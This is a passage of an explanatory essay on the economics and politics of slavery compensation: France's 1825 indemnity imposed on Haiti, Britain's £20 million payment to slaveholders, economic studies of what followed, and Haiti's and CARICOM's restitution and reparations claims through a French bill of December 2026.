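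- If they had no such papers, they could state how many people they had held. The commission valued each person at between 2,000 and 4,500 francs, depending on their work, and awarded a tenth of that.

The last method explicitly counted enslaved people. New York Times reporters told the WNYC radio programme *How France Indebted Haiti, Twice* that they had concluded from the commission's papers that families received money for human property as well as for land.

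BnF notes that the commission's prices per person were higher than what buyers had paid in the late 1780s. The commission had derived its prices from the colony's total production, which suggests that they also included part of the value of the fields and mills. The totals are consistent with this. A tenth of 2,000 to 4,500 francs for each of 450,000 people comes to between 90 million and about 200 million francs, roughly the size of the whole indemnity with nothing added for land.

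The evidence partly supports both descriptions. France paid claimants for lost estates and did not set up a separate fund for slaves as Britain did. But it valued the estates as they had been in 1789, with their workers still enslaved. Without them, a plantation would have needed hired labour and been worth far less. If enslaved people generally made up 30 to 60 per cent of an estate's value, they accounted for between 27 million and 54 million of the 90 million francs. The settlement did not keep Pétion's condition that Haiti should pay nothing for people.

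### How heavy the burden was

The indemnity equalled about 15 per cent of the French state's annual revenue and at least ten times Haiti's. In the same month as the ordinance, France voted to compensate nobles whose land the Revolution had confiscated, which cost about 30 francs per French person. The Haitian indemnity cost more than 200 francs per Haitian, and 120 after the 1838 cut.

Simon Henochsberg's thesis *Public Debt and Slavery* (2016), which both The New York Times and Oosterlinck and colleagues rely on, estimates Haiti's output in 1825 at 54 million francs. The original indemnity therefore equalled about 2.8 years of output. Britain's £20 million, by comparison, was about 5 per cent of one year's British output. Haiti kept no national accounts in 1825, so the estimate is a rough reconstruction. It may also be low, because exports alone had brought in 30 million francs in 1823 and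 most Haitians also grew their own food.

BnF puts payments on the foreign debt at half of the government's revenue between 1838 and 1844, but at 15 per cent by 1870. The payments averaged 5 per cent of national income a year between 1840 and 1915, according to the Brazilian institute IHU (2022).

The New York Times added up the payments themselves for "The Ransom", its series of 2022. Its reporters worked through the archives of the Caisse and the French foreign ministry, and arrived at 112.3 million francs:

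| Payment | Million francs | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity, apart from the 24 million that Haiti borrowed | 66.0 | 1826–1878 |
| Principal and interest on the loan of 1825 | 41.1 | 1831–1888 |
| Late fees | 5.2 | 1873–1888 |
| Total | 112.3 | |

The reporters left the borrowed 24 million francs out of the indemnity because Haiti paid for it by repaying the loan. They also excluded the loan of 1875 and everything after it. Where they found only a lump sum for a period, they spread it evenly over the years. They also had to assume a price of 500 francs for each bond Haiti bought back before 1839. These choices could change the total by a few million francs, but it is reliable enough to show roughly what Haiti paid.

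### From 112 million francs to $115 billion

The New York Times converted each year's payments from francs into dollars and adjusted them for American inflation up to 2021, which gave a total of about $560 million. The series then estimated how much Haiti had lost because the money left the country. If the money had stayed and grown at the same pace as Haiti's actual economy, it would have added $21 billion over time. The New Republic gives the full range as $21 billion to $115 billion. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Haiti's Forced Payments to Enslavers Cost Economy $21 Billion* (2022) explains that the higher figure assumes Haiti would have grown as fast as its Latin American neighbours. Fourteen experts agreed that the loss was at least $21 billion, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

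Oosterlinck and colleagues had made similar calculations a year earlier. They asked what the 90 million francs would be worth in 2020 if Haiti had put the money in a fund in 1825 and never touched it.

| What the fund earned each year, after inflation | Value in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $450 million |
| The change in the price of gold | $1.6 billion |
| 1 per cent | $2.9 billion |
| 2.1 per cent, about Haiti's own growth rate | $22 billion |
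| 3 per cent | $125 billion |
| 4 per cent | Nearly $800 billion |

Compound growth over almost two centuries accounts for nearly all of the larger figures. Increasing the growth rate by two percentage points raises the estimate from $2.9 billion to $125 billion, and the right rate cannot be determined from archival records.

The economists acknowledged weaknesses in this calculation. It overstates the loss by assuming that Haiti would have left a fund larger than its yearly output untouched for 190 years. No government does that, and rulers such as François and Jean-Claude Duvalier would probably have stolen the money. The calculation could also understate the loss, if the debt helped to produce bad governments in the first place or kept Haiti from building schools and roads.

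They therefore tried a second method, based on research suggesting that heavy foreign debt slows growth in income per person by one or two percentage points a year. If Haiti had grown one point faster since 1844, average income in 2018 would have been about $8,100 instead of $1,400. This is the source of the often repeated claim that Haitians could have been nearly six times richer. The method gave a loss of $1.1 trillion, or $51 billion if the effect was one-fifth as large. The $51 billion figure is a miscalculation, because raising growth from 0.6 to 0.8 per cent a year would have given an average income of about $2,000, not $1,700, and a loss of about $100 billion.

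The main difficulty with this method is timing. Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share an island, had similar incomes per person in 1960. After that, Dominican incomes grew by about 3 per cent a year while Haitian incomes stagnated, although Haiti's foreign debt was by then very small. The indemnity could explain this gap only if it did lasting damage, for instance to institutions or education, that took more than seventy years to show. Oosterlinck and colleagues think this is possible but do not demonstrate it.

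*Vodou Economics on the NYT on Haiti* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the same objection about 1960. It also quotes Craig Palsson, an economic historian of Haiti, who complained that the New York Times series lacked nuance and made causal claims it could not prove. The Haitian historian Pierre Buteau told the Miami Herald that the debt alone does not explain Haiti's instability. None of them defends the indemnity. Their objections do not affect the figure of 112 million francs, but they weaken the estimates of lost growth, especially the highest ones.

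### Compensation, the price of a treaty, or ransom

The king called the payment compensation, and in some ways it was, because the money went to people who had lost property, roughly in proportion to their losses. Louis-Guillaume Ternaux, a French opponent of slavery, considered it an act of justice, though he also helped to underwrite the loan. The case for calling it compensation is strongest for land, because the Haitian state had confiscated estates and kept them. But planters had paid for many of those buildings and fields with the profits of unpaid labour, so a full account between the two sides would hardly have left Haitians owing money.

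"Compensation" is the wrong word for the part of Haiti's payment that covered enslaved people. Even if slaveholders were entitled to compensation, France would have owed it, because France had abolished slavery by its own decree. The Haitian government pointed out that any indemnity for abolition should come from the French treasury. France paid its own nobles an indemnity in 1825 and paid slaveholders in its remaining colonies in 1849. Some of the colonists eventually came to agree with the Haitians, arguing when Haiti stopped paying that France had given away their property and should pay them.

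The payment also looks like the price of a treaty. Boyer had offered money for recognition before any squadron arrived, and other countries recognised Haiti once France had. Brazil made a comparable bargain around the same time, borrowing in London to compensate Portugal for accepting its independence. But Charles X had avoided making a treaty. The *Annual Register*, a British yearbook, noted in 1826 that no Haitian minister had signed the document and described it as treating Boyer as a French viceroy. When critics in Paris asked how a king could give away territory without parliament, his ministers replied that France was at war with Haiti. The two countries did not conclude a treaty in the ordinary sense until 1838.

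Before the warships arrived, Boyer was apparently willing to pay 80 or 100 million francs for recognition. With them offshore, he accepted 150 million and halved the duties on French trade. The threat from the squadron therefore accounts for at least 50 million francs of the promised sum, as well as the lost duties. Even the earlier offers were not freely made, since what Haitians most wanted from France was an end to the danger of invasion.

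This is why ransom is the most accurate of the three descriptions. A ransom buys relief from a harm that its recipient is threatening to cause, and France could offer Haiti safety only because France was threatening it. In 1843, the politician and abolitionist Victor Schœlcher wrote that the indemnity made the victors pay in money for what they had already paid for in blood. LDH's *Haïti, 1825* (2025) opens with this passage.

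The word "ransom" leaves out part of the case. Haiti gained lasting recognition, and France was weaker than its fleet suggested, since it had lost an army in its last attempt at conquest. Christophe had refused to pay and kept his kingdom until he died. Boyer may have given in to a threat that France could not have carried very far, but he could not know this in July 1825.

### What consent under threat is worth

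Boyer agreed to pay, and the Senate confirmed the agreement. Agreement normally justifies a payment because the payer could have refused and kept what was already theirs. Boyer could not do that, because refusing meant a blockade. His acceptance shows only that he thought paying would be less bad than refusing. A stronger threat might have made him promise 200 million francs, but his consent would not have made Haiti owe the extra 50 million.

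One reply is that this reasoning would cancel most peace treaties, since defeated governments usually sign them under threat. Lawyers in 1825 therefore generally treated such treaties as binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force, but it does not apply to earlier agreements. A practical argument for the old rule is that wars would last longer if a loser's promises were not binding, but this fits Haiti badly because Haiti had won its war. The historian Marlene Daut told the Miami Herald that France "created a debt where there was none". Oosterlinck and colleagues add that powerful states usually sent gunboats to collect existing debts, whereas France used them to create a new one.

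The treaty of 1838 is better evidence of real agreement. By then Haiti had withheld the indemnity for about ten years without being invaded, and it used this as leverage to halve the balance and get the unconditional recognition that Charles X had refused. It could perhaps have repudiated the debt altogether. But French warships were again present, and the two sides were bargaining over how much to reduce a sum that France had imposed by force, so Haiti's success in 1838 does not make the original demand fair.

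Boyer's agreement gave those who held the colonists' old estates a safer title, but small farmers paid most of the cost through duties on their coffee. In 1826 his government introduced a stricter Rural Code, enforced by the army, to make these farmers produce more for export. Farmers who had won their freedom from plantation owners now had to work harder to compensate those owners. When chests of coin left for France, crowds sang that the white French were asking for money and that Haitians would give them bullets and cannon instead.

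## What followed for the economy when owners were paid and when they were not

Haiti's payments left the country, but about half of Britain's £20 million stayed in Britain, where its recipients could invest it. Any part the compensation played in building Victorian Britain's railways and factories is separate from the economic effects of plantation profits, which slaveholders had been earning for almost two centuries before 1834.

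### Slave wealth and British industry

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had financed the Industrial Revolution. Critics replied that the profits were too small. By conventional estimates the slave trade earned only about 0.5 per cent of national output, although the economist Barbara Solow put the profits of slaveholding at around 5 per cent. National totals cannot settle the argument, because so much else in Britain was changing at the same time.

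Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, compared places within England and Wales instead. They used the compensation records, which give recipients' addresses and the number of people they had held, as a census of slave wealth. They divided the two countries into 849 hexagons, each small enough for someone to walk to work from the edge to the centre. Hexagons with more slaveholders had fewer people in farming, more in manufacturing, and more cotton mills.

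That pattern could have arisen because places that were already rich bought more slaves. To rule this out, Heblich and colleagues used the weather at sea, which had by chance increased slaveholding in some places more than in others.

1. Bad winds lengthened the voyage from Africa to the Americas. Ten extra days raised the death rate among the captives by 2.3 percentage points, or about eight more deaths on a ship carrying 350.
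2. Each death cost the traders a sale, and traders who had lost more captives were likelier to quit. After five voyages, over a third of the owners with below-average deaths carried on, compared with less than a fifth of the others.
3. Traders who stayed in the business often became plantation owners, and they passed on tips and contacts to relatives and friends at home.
4. Using family trees, Heblich and colleagues located 5,005 ancestors of 825 traders. Places whose traders had lost fewer captives had more slaveholders in 1833.

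They then looked only at the part of each area's slaveholding that this chain could predict. On that basis, doubling the number of enslaved people held by an area's residents raised property values by 17 per cent and the number of cotton mills in the late 1830s by 62 per cent. Two checks support the result. Areas with lucky and unlucky traders had been about equally wealthy in 1086 and 1334, long before the slave trade. And in places where traders' families had lived but nobody held slaves in 1833, luck at sea had little connection with later industry.

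The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For property values, the estimate based on voyages is nearly five times as large as the one from a simple comparison of places. Heblich and colleagues suggest that slave wealth mattered most in small places with little other capital, which is reasonable but hard to verify. When they used only deaths predicted from the weather, they could no longer detect an effect on the mills of 1788.

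To estimate the effect on the whole country, they built a model of the economy and removed slavery investments from it. They worked backwards from the compensation to estimate plantation income. Suppose an owner received £100. Compensation was about 40 per cent of the market price, so the people he had held would have sold for about £250. A whole plantation was typically worth three times the market price of its enslaved workers, or £750 in this case. At a 10 per cent return, it brought in £75 a year.

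With incomes calculated this way, Britain in the model was 3.5 per cent richer in 1833 than it would have been without slavery, a gain equal to about ten years of growth at the time. Owners of capital gained 11 per cent and workers 3 per cent, while landlords lost almost 1 per cent. In the areas most involved in slavery, total income was more than 40 per cent higher. Other plausible assumptions gave a national gain of between 1 and 4 per cent. This is a large gain from one kind of investment, but Britain could evidently have industrialised without it.

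None of this measures the effect of the £20 million, which Heblich and colleagues deliberately left out. Their employment figures date from 1831 and their first count of mills from 1788, so the compensation cannot explain either. They wrongly state that nobody was paid before December 1837. Agents were collecting awards at the Bank of England well before then, but few mills can have been built with the money in time for the later mill count.

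### What recipients did with the money

Some recipients certainly invested in industry. Eight of the fifteen founders of the firm that built the Great Western Cotton Works in Bristol appear in the compensation records, and a ninth was a slaveholder's son. The works opened in 1838. The London team that built the database of claimants also found many of them in the lists of railway subscribers that Parliament printed in 1837 and the mid-1840s. But a rich man who received £5,000 in compensation and bought £5,000 of railway shares might have bought the shares anyway.

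The second Earl of Harewood received £26,307 in compensation under the Act of 1833 for 1,277 enslaved people. Three of his relatives had taken part in slaving voyages between 1699 and 1736, and by 1787 the family owned 27,000 acres in the Caribbean. Money from slavery paid for much of Harewood House in Yorkshire. None of the compensation did, though visitors sometimes hear otherwise, because the family had finished building the house more than sixty years before the award.

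Even a complete record of what recipients bought would overstate the effect of compensation on investment. The Treasury borrowed £15 million from investors who could otherwise have put that money into railways. Taxpayers then paid roughly £700,000 a year in interest, which left them less to spend or save. Compensation therefore raised total investment only if slaveholders invested more of the money than the lenders and taxpayers would have, and nobody has measured whether they did.

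By 1850 investors had put roughly £240 million into British railways. Compensation could have supplied at most about 4 per cent of that, even if every pound that stayed in Britain had gone into railway shares.

The compensation probably mattered more in the colonies, where capital was scarce and the cash came from outside. The historian Aaron Graham traced about £1.5 million of it into new banks in the Caribbean, Mauritius and South Africa. These banks lent cheaply to former owners, who could then pay wages without giving up their estates. In Graham's view, this delayed, by a generation or more, many of the social changes abolitionists had hoped for.

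### Underpaid owners at the Cape

The best evidence on how compensation affected slaveholders comes from the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, because officials there recorded both the value they assigned to each enslaved person and the amount the owner received. *The New Economics of Cape Slavery*, by the economic historian Johan Fourie, surveys recent research based on 37,411 of these valuations.

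The British government allotted the Cape £1,247,000. Local appraisers valued people individually, but the commissioners paid a set rate for each class, as they did elsewhere, and owners could not bargain. If the rate for a class was £50, an owner whose skilled man was appraised at £120 lost £70, while an owner whose ailing man was appraised at £40 gained £10. Researchers can compare owners who lost a lot with owners who lost little because the shortfalls were close to accidental, though not random, since they depended on whom an owner had held.

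*When Cape Slavery Ended* (2020) cites an often-repeated estimate that Afrikaner owners lost four-fifths of the value of the people they held. This is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' calculation, which gave every colony 44 per cent of its valuation. Agents took some of the compensation. The Cape Town merchants Thomson, Watson & Co. handled about a tenth of the colony's total, mostly by buying claims at a discount. For one London investor, they spent £5,000 on claims that paid £5,736. An owner who sold on those terms would have received about 39 per cent of the average value, plus four years of apprenticeship.

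In *Legacies of loss*, Martins, Cilliers and Fourie (2023) linked the claims to family trees and found that owners with larger losses died slightly younger. The effect was mostly confined to older owners, and their surviving children lived as long as anyone else's. In a paper on farms in Stellenbosch, Martins (2020) concluded that the shortfalls were an important reason output varied after emancipation, because owners had lost capital as well as workers.

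Later evidence weakens two larger claims about the effects of compensation at the Cape. Thousands of Dutch-speaking farmers left the colony from the mid-1830s in the Great Trek, which older histories blamed on poor compensation. Fourie and a colleague matched the emigrants to the 1825 census and found that they had owned fewer slaves than the people who stayed. Most of the colony's trade boom of 1836 to 1841, which other historians credited to compensation, came from a tax loophole that made it profitable to ship foreign coffee to Britain by way of the Cape.

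The compensation also did not secure the former owners' position permanently. *The Decline of the Cape Gentry* describes what followed for them as "agricultural innovation and routine insolvency", since freed workers could now move about and bargain over wages. The freed people started with much less, and by the 1840s those in Cape Town lived mainly in cheap alleys and cellars near the harbour.

### Slaveholding families in the American South

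Southern slaveholders lost far more than the Cape's owners and, apart from a few in Maryland, received nothing. Claudia Goldin estimates that the people they held had been worth nearly two-thirds of national output in 1860.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, followed white Southern families through the census, which asked households about their property in both 1860 and 1870. The personal property reported in 1860 included enslaved people. Suppose two men each had $20,000 before the war, one entirely in land and the other half in land and half in enslaved people. Both lived through the war and saw their land fall in value, but only the second lost $10,000 to abolition. By comparing families like these, Ager and colleagues could separate much of the effect of abolition from that of the war.

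In 1870, families who had held more slaves were substantially poorer than other families who had once been just as rich. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Ager and colleagues think that marriages and connections to other elite families may have helped. Inherited skill in running a business seems to have mattered less.

This comparison cannot show that the South recovered, because the sons caught up with the sons of other formerly rich white Southerners in a region that stayed poor for decades. Slaveholders may also have lost more than their neighbours in other ways, for instance by buying more Confederate bonds. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the sons' recovery has to be inferred from evidence such as their occupations.

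The result still weakens one common argument for compensation, that abolition without it would ruin slaveholding families. Uncompensated abolition made these families much poorer, but their heirs regained their relative position without public money. The children of the Cape's underpaid owners also seem to have suffered no lasting harm, at least to their health.

### Why a loss to owners need not be a loss to society

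Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that abolition made the country much better off, even though Southern farm output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. They weigh output against the costs of producing it, including those borne by enslaved people.

A free worker can refuse a job unless the pay makes up for the hardship. Slaveholders could force people to work for less. They therefore used enslaved labour for work that was worth less than the hardship it caused, and would have stopped if they had been made to compensate the workers in full.

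By Hornbeck and Logan's estimates, which average over adults and children, an enslaved person on a Southern farm produced about $60 a year, of which $30 went on food, clothing and shelter and $30 went to the owner. A free person on a Southern farm produced about $40 and kept it. After emancipation, planters had to offer about two and a half times the usual pay to get anyone to work in gangs as before, and most freed people refused even that. At two and a half times $40, the work had cost an enslaved person at least $100 a year.

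On those figures, an enslaved person received $30 and bore costs of $100, a loss of $70, while the owner gained $30. Together they were $40 worse off than if nobody had done the work. Emancipation took $30 from the owner and spared the worker a loss of $70, for a net gain of $40, even though output fell from $60 to $40.

Gang labour was only one of the things slavery did to people, so Hornbeck and Logan also tried broader measures of the cost.

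| What the cost includes | Cost per person per year | Net gain from emancipation | Gain for 4 million people, as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang labour only | $100 | $40 | 4 per cent |
| Gang labour and control of the person's remaining time | $180 | $120 | 12 per cent |
| The value people place on their own lives | $420 | $360 | 35 per cent |

The last row uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists work out from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If someone wants 150 per cent more pay to accept a 1 per cent greater chance of dying in a year, the implied value is 150 times their income. For someone earning $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 per cent interest. Hornbeck and Logan chose this measure partly because many people risked death to escape slavery, and some who had been freed said they would rather die than go back.

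The top figure depends heavily on that choice. Accepting pay for a slightly more dangerous job is very different from losing one's freedom, so the true cost could be lower or higher. The bottom figure is firmer because it is based on what freed people turned down. It is also high enough to support the argument, since emancipation produced a net gain as long as slavery cost a person more than $60 a year. The estimates leave out the cost of the war, and the gains would not have appeared in national income.

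In *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, a comment on an earlier version of their paper, DeLong (2023) points out that the freed gained more than the published total, which is net of the owners' losses. In the top estimate, the freed gained $1.56 billion a year and the owners lost $120 million, leaving a net gain of $1.44 billion.

Even if freedom was worth much more to enslaved people than to their owners, most could not buy it because they had no money, could not borrow against their future wages, and needed the owner's permission. Where those obstacles were lower, people did buy their freedom. In Cape Town, for example, purchase was the most common recorded route for the 1,266 people freed between 1825 and 1834.

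Paying owners would have moved money from taxpayers to slaveholders without changing the size of the gain from emancipation or its worth to the freed. Payment also did not keep output up. Owners in Jamaica received £6 million, but the island's sugar production still fell by about half between the early 1830s and the 1840s, because there too people left the plantations or worked fewer hours once they could. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that giving every freed family in the United States forty acres would have cost about 15 per cent of one year's output. By Goldin's figures, buying out the owners would have cost over four times as much.

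Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) reach a different result for output. In their model, emancipation raised national output by 9.1 per cent and ended slaveholders' profits, while free workers lost 0.7 per cent. Farming shrank, but manufacturing and services grew by more as freed people moved to the North. The results differ mostly because Hornbeck and Logan assume that freed people stayed on Southern farms. That assumption is closer to what happened in the first fifty years, since about nine in ten Black Americans still lived in the South in 1910 and the gains from migration came later, to the grandchildren of freed people.

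### Whether other property became less safe

After abolition without payment, if the precedent argument was right, governments should have gone on to seize other property, lenders should have demanded higher interest, and people should have invested less.

France's abolition of slavery in 1794 is no use as a test of what happens to an economy when owners are not paid, because the revolutionaries were already confiscating other property. They had taken the Church's land in 1789 and begun seizing the estates of nobles who fled abroad in 1792. The government defaulted on most of its debt in 1797, but that also followed years of war and paper money.

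In the United States, abolition was followed by little confiscation of other property. During the war General William Sherman set aside coastal land in South Carolina, Georgia and Florida for freed families, but President Andrew Johnson soon gave most of it back to the former slaveholders. Thaddeus Stevens, a Republican leader in the House, proposed breaking up the estates of the richest Confederates, but Congress refused. Further confiscation was most likely in this period, when the owners had been defeated and four million freed people needed land.

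The Fourteenth Amendment barred payment for emancipated slaves, but the courts later used it to strengthen protection for owners of other property. In *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad v. Chicago* (1897), the Supreme Court held that the amendment required states to pay for property they took, as the federal government already had to.

Investors did not behave as if they were frightened either. The federal government had borrowed at 6 per cent or more during the war and was selling bonds at 4 per cent by 1879. The railway network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 93,000 in 1880. Peace and a growing population account for much of this, so abolition may still have discouraged some investment, but other factors must have outweighed any such effect.

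The South's financial troubles after abolition give the precedent argument only limited support. Most of the region's banks failed, and small farmers paid ruinous interest to local merchants, but the banks failed largely because they had lent to the Confederacy. In the 1870s and 1880s, most of the former Confederate states refused to pay part of their debts. These were mainly bonds that Reconstruction governments had issued, and Mississippi and Florida had also repudiated debts in the 1840s, when slavery was secure.

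Abolition did damage credit more directly, because slaveholders could no longer borrow against the people they had held. Fourie's survey cites a study of Maryland by Felipe González, Guillermo Marshall and Suresh Naidu (2017). Before the state abolished slavery in 1864, slaveholders there were more likely to start businesses than equally wealthy people who held no slaves, and afterwards they were not. This hurt investment, but the cause was the loss of collateral rather than any doubt among lenders about planters' title to their land. Compensation would have softened the loss by replacing the collateral with cash, as it did at the Cape.

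The war makes it impossible to measure these effects precisely. Within four years of abolition, it wrecked Southern property, killed a large share of the region's young men and wiped out its currency. Comparisons within the South, like those of Ager and colleagues, can remove much of the war's effect from estimates of what slaveholders lost, but they can't show how abolition affected confidence in property everywhere, because everyone compared lived under the same government.

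Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 without payment and without a war, so it offers a cleaner test. In 1886 its government had sold 5 per cent bonds in London at 95, which gave lenders about 5.3 per cent a year. In 1889 it sold 4 per cent bonds at 90, which gave about 4.4 per cent. Interest rates were falling elsewhere too, but foreign lenders did not take abolition as a sign that Brazil would stop honouring its obligations. Investors at home put large sums into new companies, in a boom that ended in a crash from 1891. Part of the boom came from the government's loosening of credit, which was partly meant to appease planters demanding compensation.

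Brazil's refusal to pay slaveholders lost the monarchy political support, and few planters defended Emperor Pedro II when army officers overthrew him in November 1889. Yet the republic that replaced him guaranteed property in its 1891 constitution and required the state to pay in advance for anything it took. Abolition without payment did not alarm other property owners in Brazil, but slavery there was already collapsing by 1888, and most investors had expected it to end. No country has abolished slavery at its height, in peacetime and without payment, so no example shows whether doing so would alarm other owners.

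## Claims to get the money back

After abolition, most of the people asking governments for money were former slaveholders. Now the governments of Haiti and the former British colonies in the Caribbean are asking for money on behalf of the descendants of the enslaved. Haiti mainly demands restitution, the return of an identifiable sum to the party that wrongly lost it. The former British colonies want reparations, which are redress for the wider harm of slavery, whether or not an identifiable sum changed hands. Many campaigners want both, but the two claims need different evidence.

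### Who could return what to whom

Haiti can ask France directly for restitution because its government made the payments, a French state bank collected them, and both states still exist. The archives record payments of about 112 million francs on the indemnity and the loan of 1825. Haiti has to prove only that it paid the money and that France had no right to demand it, not the losses slavery caused.

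A French government would have a weak defence if it argued that its predecessors kept very little because the bank passed nearly all the money on to former colonists. A man who robs a shop and gives the takings to his brother still owes the shopkeeper. Someone who thinks Haiti owed the colonists for their land, and who disregards the warships, could limit restitution to the share of the indemnity that covered enslaved people, roughly 27 to 54 million francs.

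Caribbean governments cannot claim Britain's £20 million in the same way, because they never paid it. Strict restitution would require the slaveholders' heirs to repay the British Treasury. The closest thing to a restitution claim against Britain is for the unpaid labour of apprenticeship, but the former owners received that labour, not the state.

### Haiti's demand, 2003 to 2025

President Jean-Bertrand Aristide made Haiti's claim official on 7 April 2003, two hundred years after the revolutionary leader Toussaint Louverture died in a French prison. Le Relief Haïti's *Haiti–France* describes the ceremony at the national pantheon museum where Aristide demanded repayment. His government put the sum at $21,685,135,571.48.

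France appointed a committee under the writer Régis Debray, which reported in January 2004 that the claim had no legal basis. Aristide left the country a month later, under pressure from France and the United States and with rebels advancing on the capital. The interim prime minister, Gérard Latortue, soon dropped the claim. Thierry Burkard, the French ambassador at the time, later told The New York Times that Aristide's removal probably had a little to do with the claim.

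In 2015 President François Hollande said in Guadeloupe that he would settle France's debt when he visited Haiti. His staff quickly explained that he had meant a moral debt.

Emmanuel Macron went further on 17 April 2025, the bicentenary of Charles X's ordinance, writing in *April 17, 1825* (2025) that the king's decision had "placed a price on the freedom of a young nation". He announced a commission of French and Haitian historians to study the indemnity and "propose recommendations to both governments" (quoted in The Star, *Macron announces joint Franco-Haiti commission to examine shared past*, 2025). Nouvian and Corbet (2025), in *France says it was unjust to Haiti*, noted that he did not directly address demands for reparations.

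Within hours of Macron's announcement, Haiti's National Committee on Restitution and Reparations (CNHRR) called it a very small step, and not in the right direction, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Macron’s Statement Draws Criticism from CNHRR* (2025). The committee wanted a commission of both countries and several disciplines to address "restitution in all its dimensions". Historians can establish what Haiti paid, but deciding what France should return also takes lawyers, economists and a government willing to pay. On the same day, members of a United Nations forum on people of African descent called for France to return the money. One of them, Gaynel Curry, also proposed an international reparations fund for Haiti, UN News reports.

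On 5 June 2025 the French National Assembly adopted the *Résolution visant à la reconnaissance, au remboursement et à la réparation* (2025). Deputies invited the government to recognise the injustice officially, consider the demands for repayment and study how France could return the double debt. They also called for an independent commission and declared that international solidarity could not count as reparation. Such resolutions express an opinion and do not bind the government.

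The historians have worked largely out of public view. Odigène (2026), in *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission*, found in February that neither body had published a report and that unequal funding was causing friction between them. In July a French deputy asked the foreign minister to say who sat on the joint commission, when it would finish and why its reports were not public. Cadalen (2026), in *Commission historique franco-haïtienne*, could name only two of its historians, Yves Saint-Geours and Gusti-Klara Gaillard Pourchet.

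### The bill of 3 December 2026

Political pressure on France grew during 2026. In March the UN General Assembly declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crimes against humanity, with European countries abstaining. Macron then marked the 25th anniversary of the Taubira law, which recognised slavery and the slave trade as a crime against humanity. An Assemblée nationale text (2026) quotes him as saying that the question of reparation must not be evaded.

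The Taubira law had left that question out. Christiane Taubira's original bill included a committee to determine the harm and examine what reparation was due, but deputies removed it before the vote. Gustave, Arrighi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposition de loi visant à la réparation des préjudices*, revived the idea in June and added Haiti. The bill they tabled has three articles:

1. A committee of qualified people would determine the harm caused by the slave trade and slavery, and examine the conditions for repairing it.
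2. Another committee would assess "the sums due" from the French state to Haiti because of the ransom of 1825, and study possible ways to return them to the Haitian people.
3. An extra tax on tobacco would cover any cost to the state. Deputies add clauses like this to get around a constitutional rule against private bills that cost the state money, and the sponsors did not expect the tax to take effect.

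The Assembly's law committee approved the bill on 25 November, and the full Assembly adopted it at first reading on 3 December, by 134 votes to 0 with 49 abstentions. Only 183 of the 577 deputies took part, though LCP's *Esclavage* (2026) calls the vote unanimous. The vote fell on a day set aside for bills from the small Green group, when attendance is often low.

The bill doesn't order any payment or, as HaitiLibre pointed out the next day, give anyone a right to compensation. In the June text, Gustave and his colleagues set no deadline for the committees and left their powers to a government decree, so an unwilling government could delay them or limit their task. The Haitian committee would also have to decide which payments to count. The bill refers to the 150 million francs that Charles X demanded, but France reduced this to 90 million in 1838. Cadalen dates the last payment to 1952,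 later than the loan records suggest.

Still, the wording matters. Asking a committee to assess "the sums due" assumes that France owes something, which no French government has accepted.

The bill now goes to the Senate, where its prospects are poor. HaitiLibre reports that senators of the right and centre worry about creating a financial liability, about time limits on legal claims and about the idea of harm passing between generations. They voted in October to repeal the Code Noir, but the repeal cost nothing. The Senate could reject the bill, never put it on the agenda, or rewrite it as a study of history and archives. If the Senate amends the bill, it returns to the Assembly, which can overrule the Senate only if the government asks it to. Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, welcomed the vote and said his government would follow the next stages closely.

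### Britain's £20 million as evidence

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a group of fifteen states, set up a reparations commission in 2013. In its ten-point plan of 2014, CARICOM asked European governments for a full apology, debt cancellation, and help with public health, literacy and technology, among other things. It did not ask for the £20 million to be paid back.

Caribbean politicians use that sum mainly to argue that Britain once accepted a duty to pay and then paid the wrong people. In 2021 the Jamaican legislator Mike Henry proposed that Britain pay the descendants of enslaved people £7.6 billion, which he considered roughly what slaveholders had received in today's money. Earl Bousquet, a St Lucian columnist, makes a similar comparison in *Commonwealth Summit ends with Britain agreeing to start discussing Reparations!* (The Voice St. Lucia, 2026), though he repeats the mistaken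 claim that the Treasury was paying slaveholders' heirs until 2015.

The grant to slaveholders is better evidence that a government can run a large compensation scheme than that it has a duty to pay reparations. Many members of Parliament may have voted for it only to get abolition through, but officials settled tens of thousands of claims within a few years. Identifying the people entitled to reparations now would be much harder, since the slaveholders of 1834 were alive and had documents. That is a problem of method, and CARICOM's plan largely avoids it by asking for public programmes instead of payments to individuals.

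Estimates of what Britain owes for slavery as a whole vary widely. In 2023 the consultancy Brattle Group put the amount at about $24 trillion, more than six times Britain's annual output. Such totals include unpaid labour, lost lives and later harm, so they depend on many more assumptions than a count of Haiti's payments.

The British government softened its position in the autumn of 2026 but still refuses to pay. Before the Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was open to a formal apology. *The UK's stance on its role in the slave trade is shifting* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him denying that British people today could be liable for wrongs committed in "a different age under different laws". He offered instead to help the poorest Commonwealth countries repay their debts over a longer period at lower interest. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch,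 opposed even an apology, calling it "a lever to wedge open the door to ask for cash".

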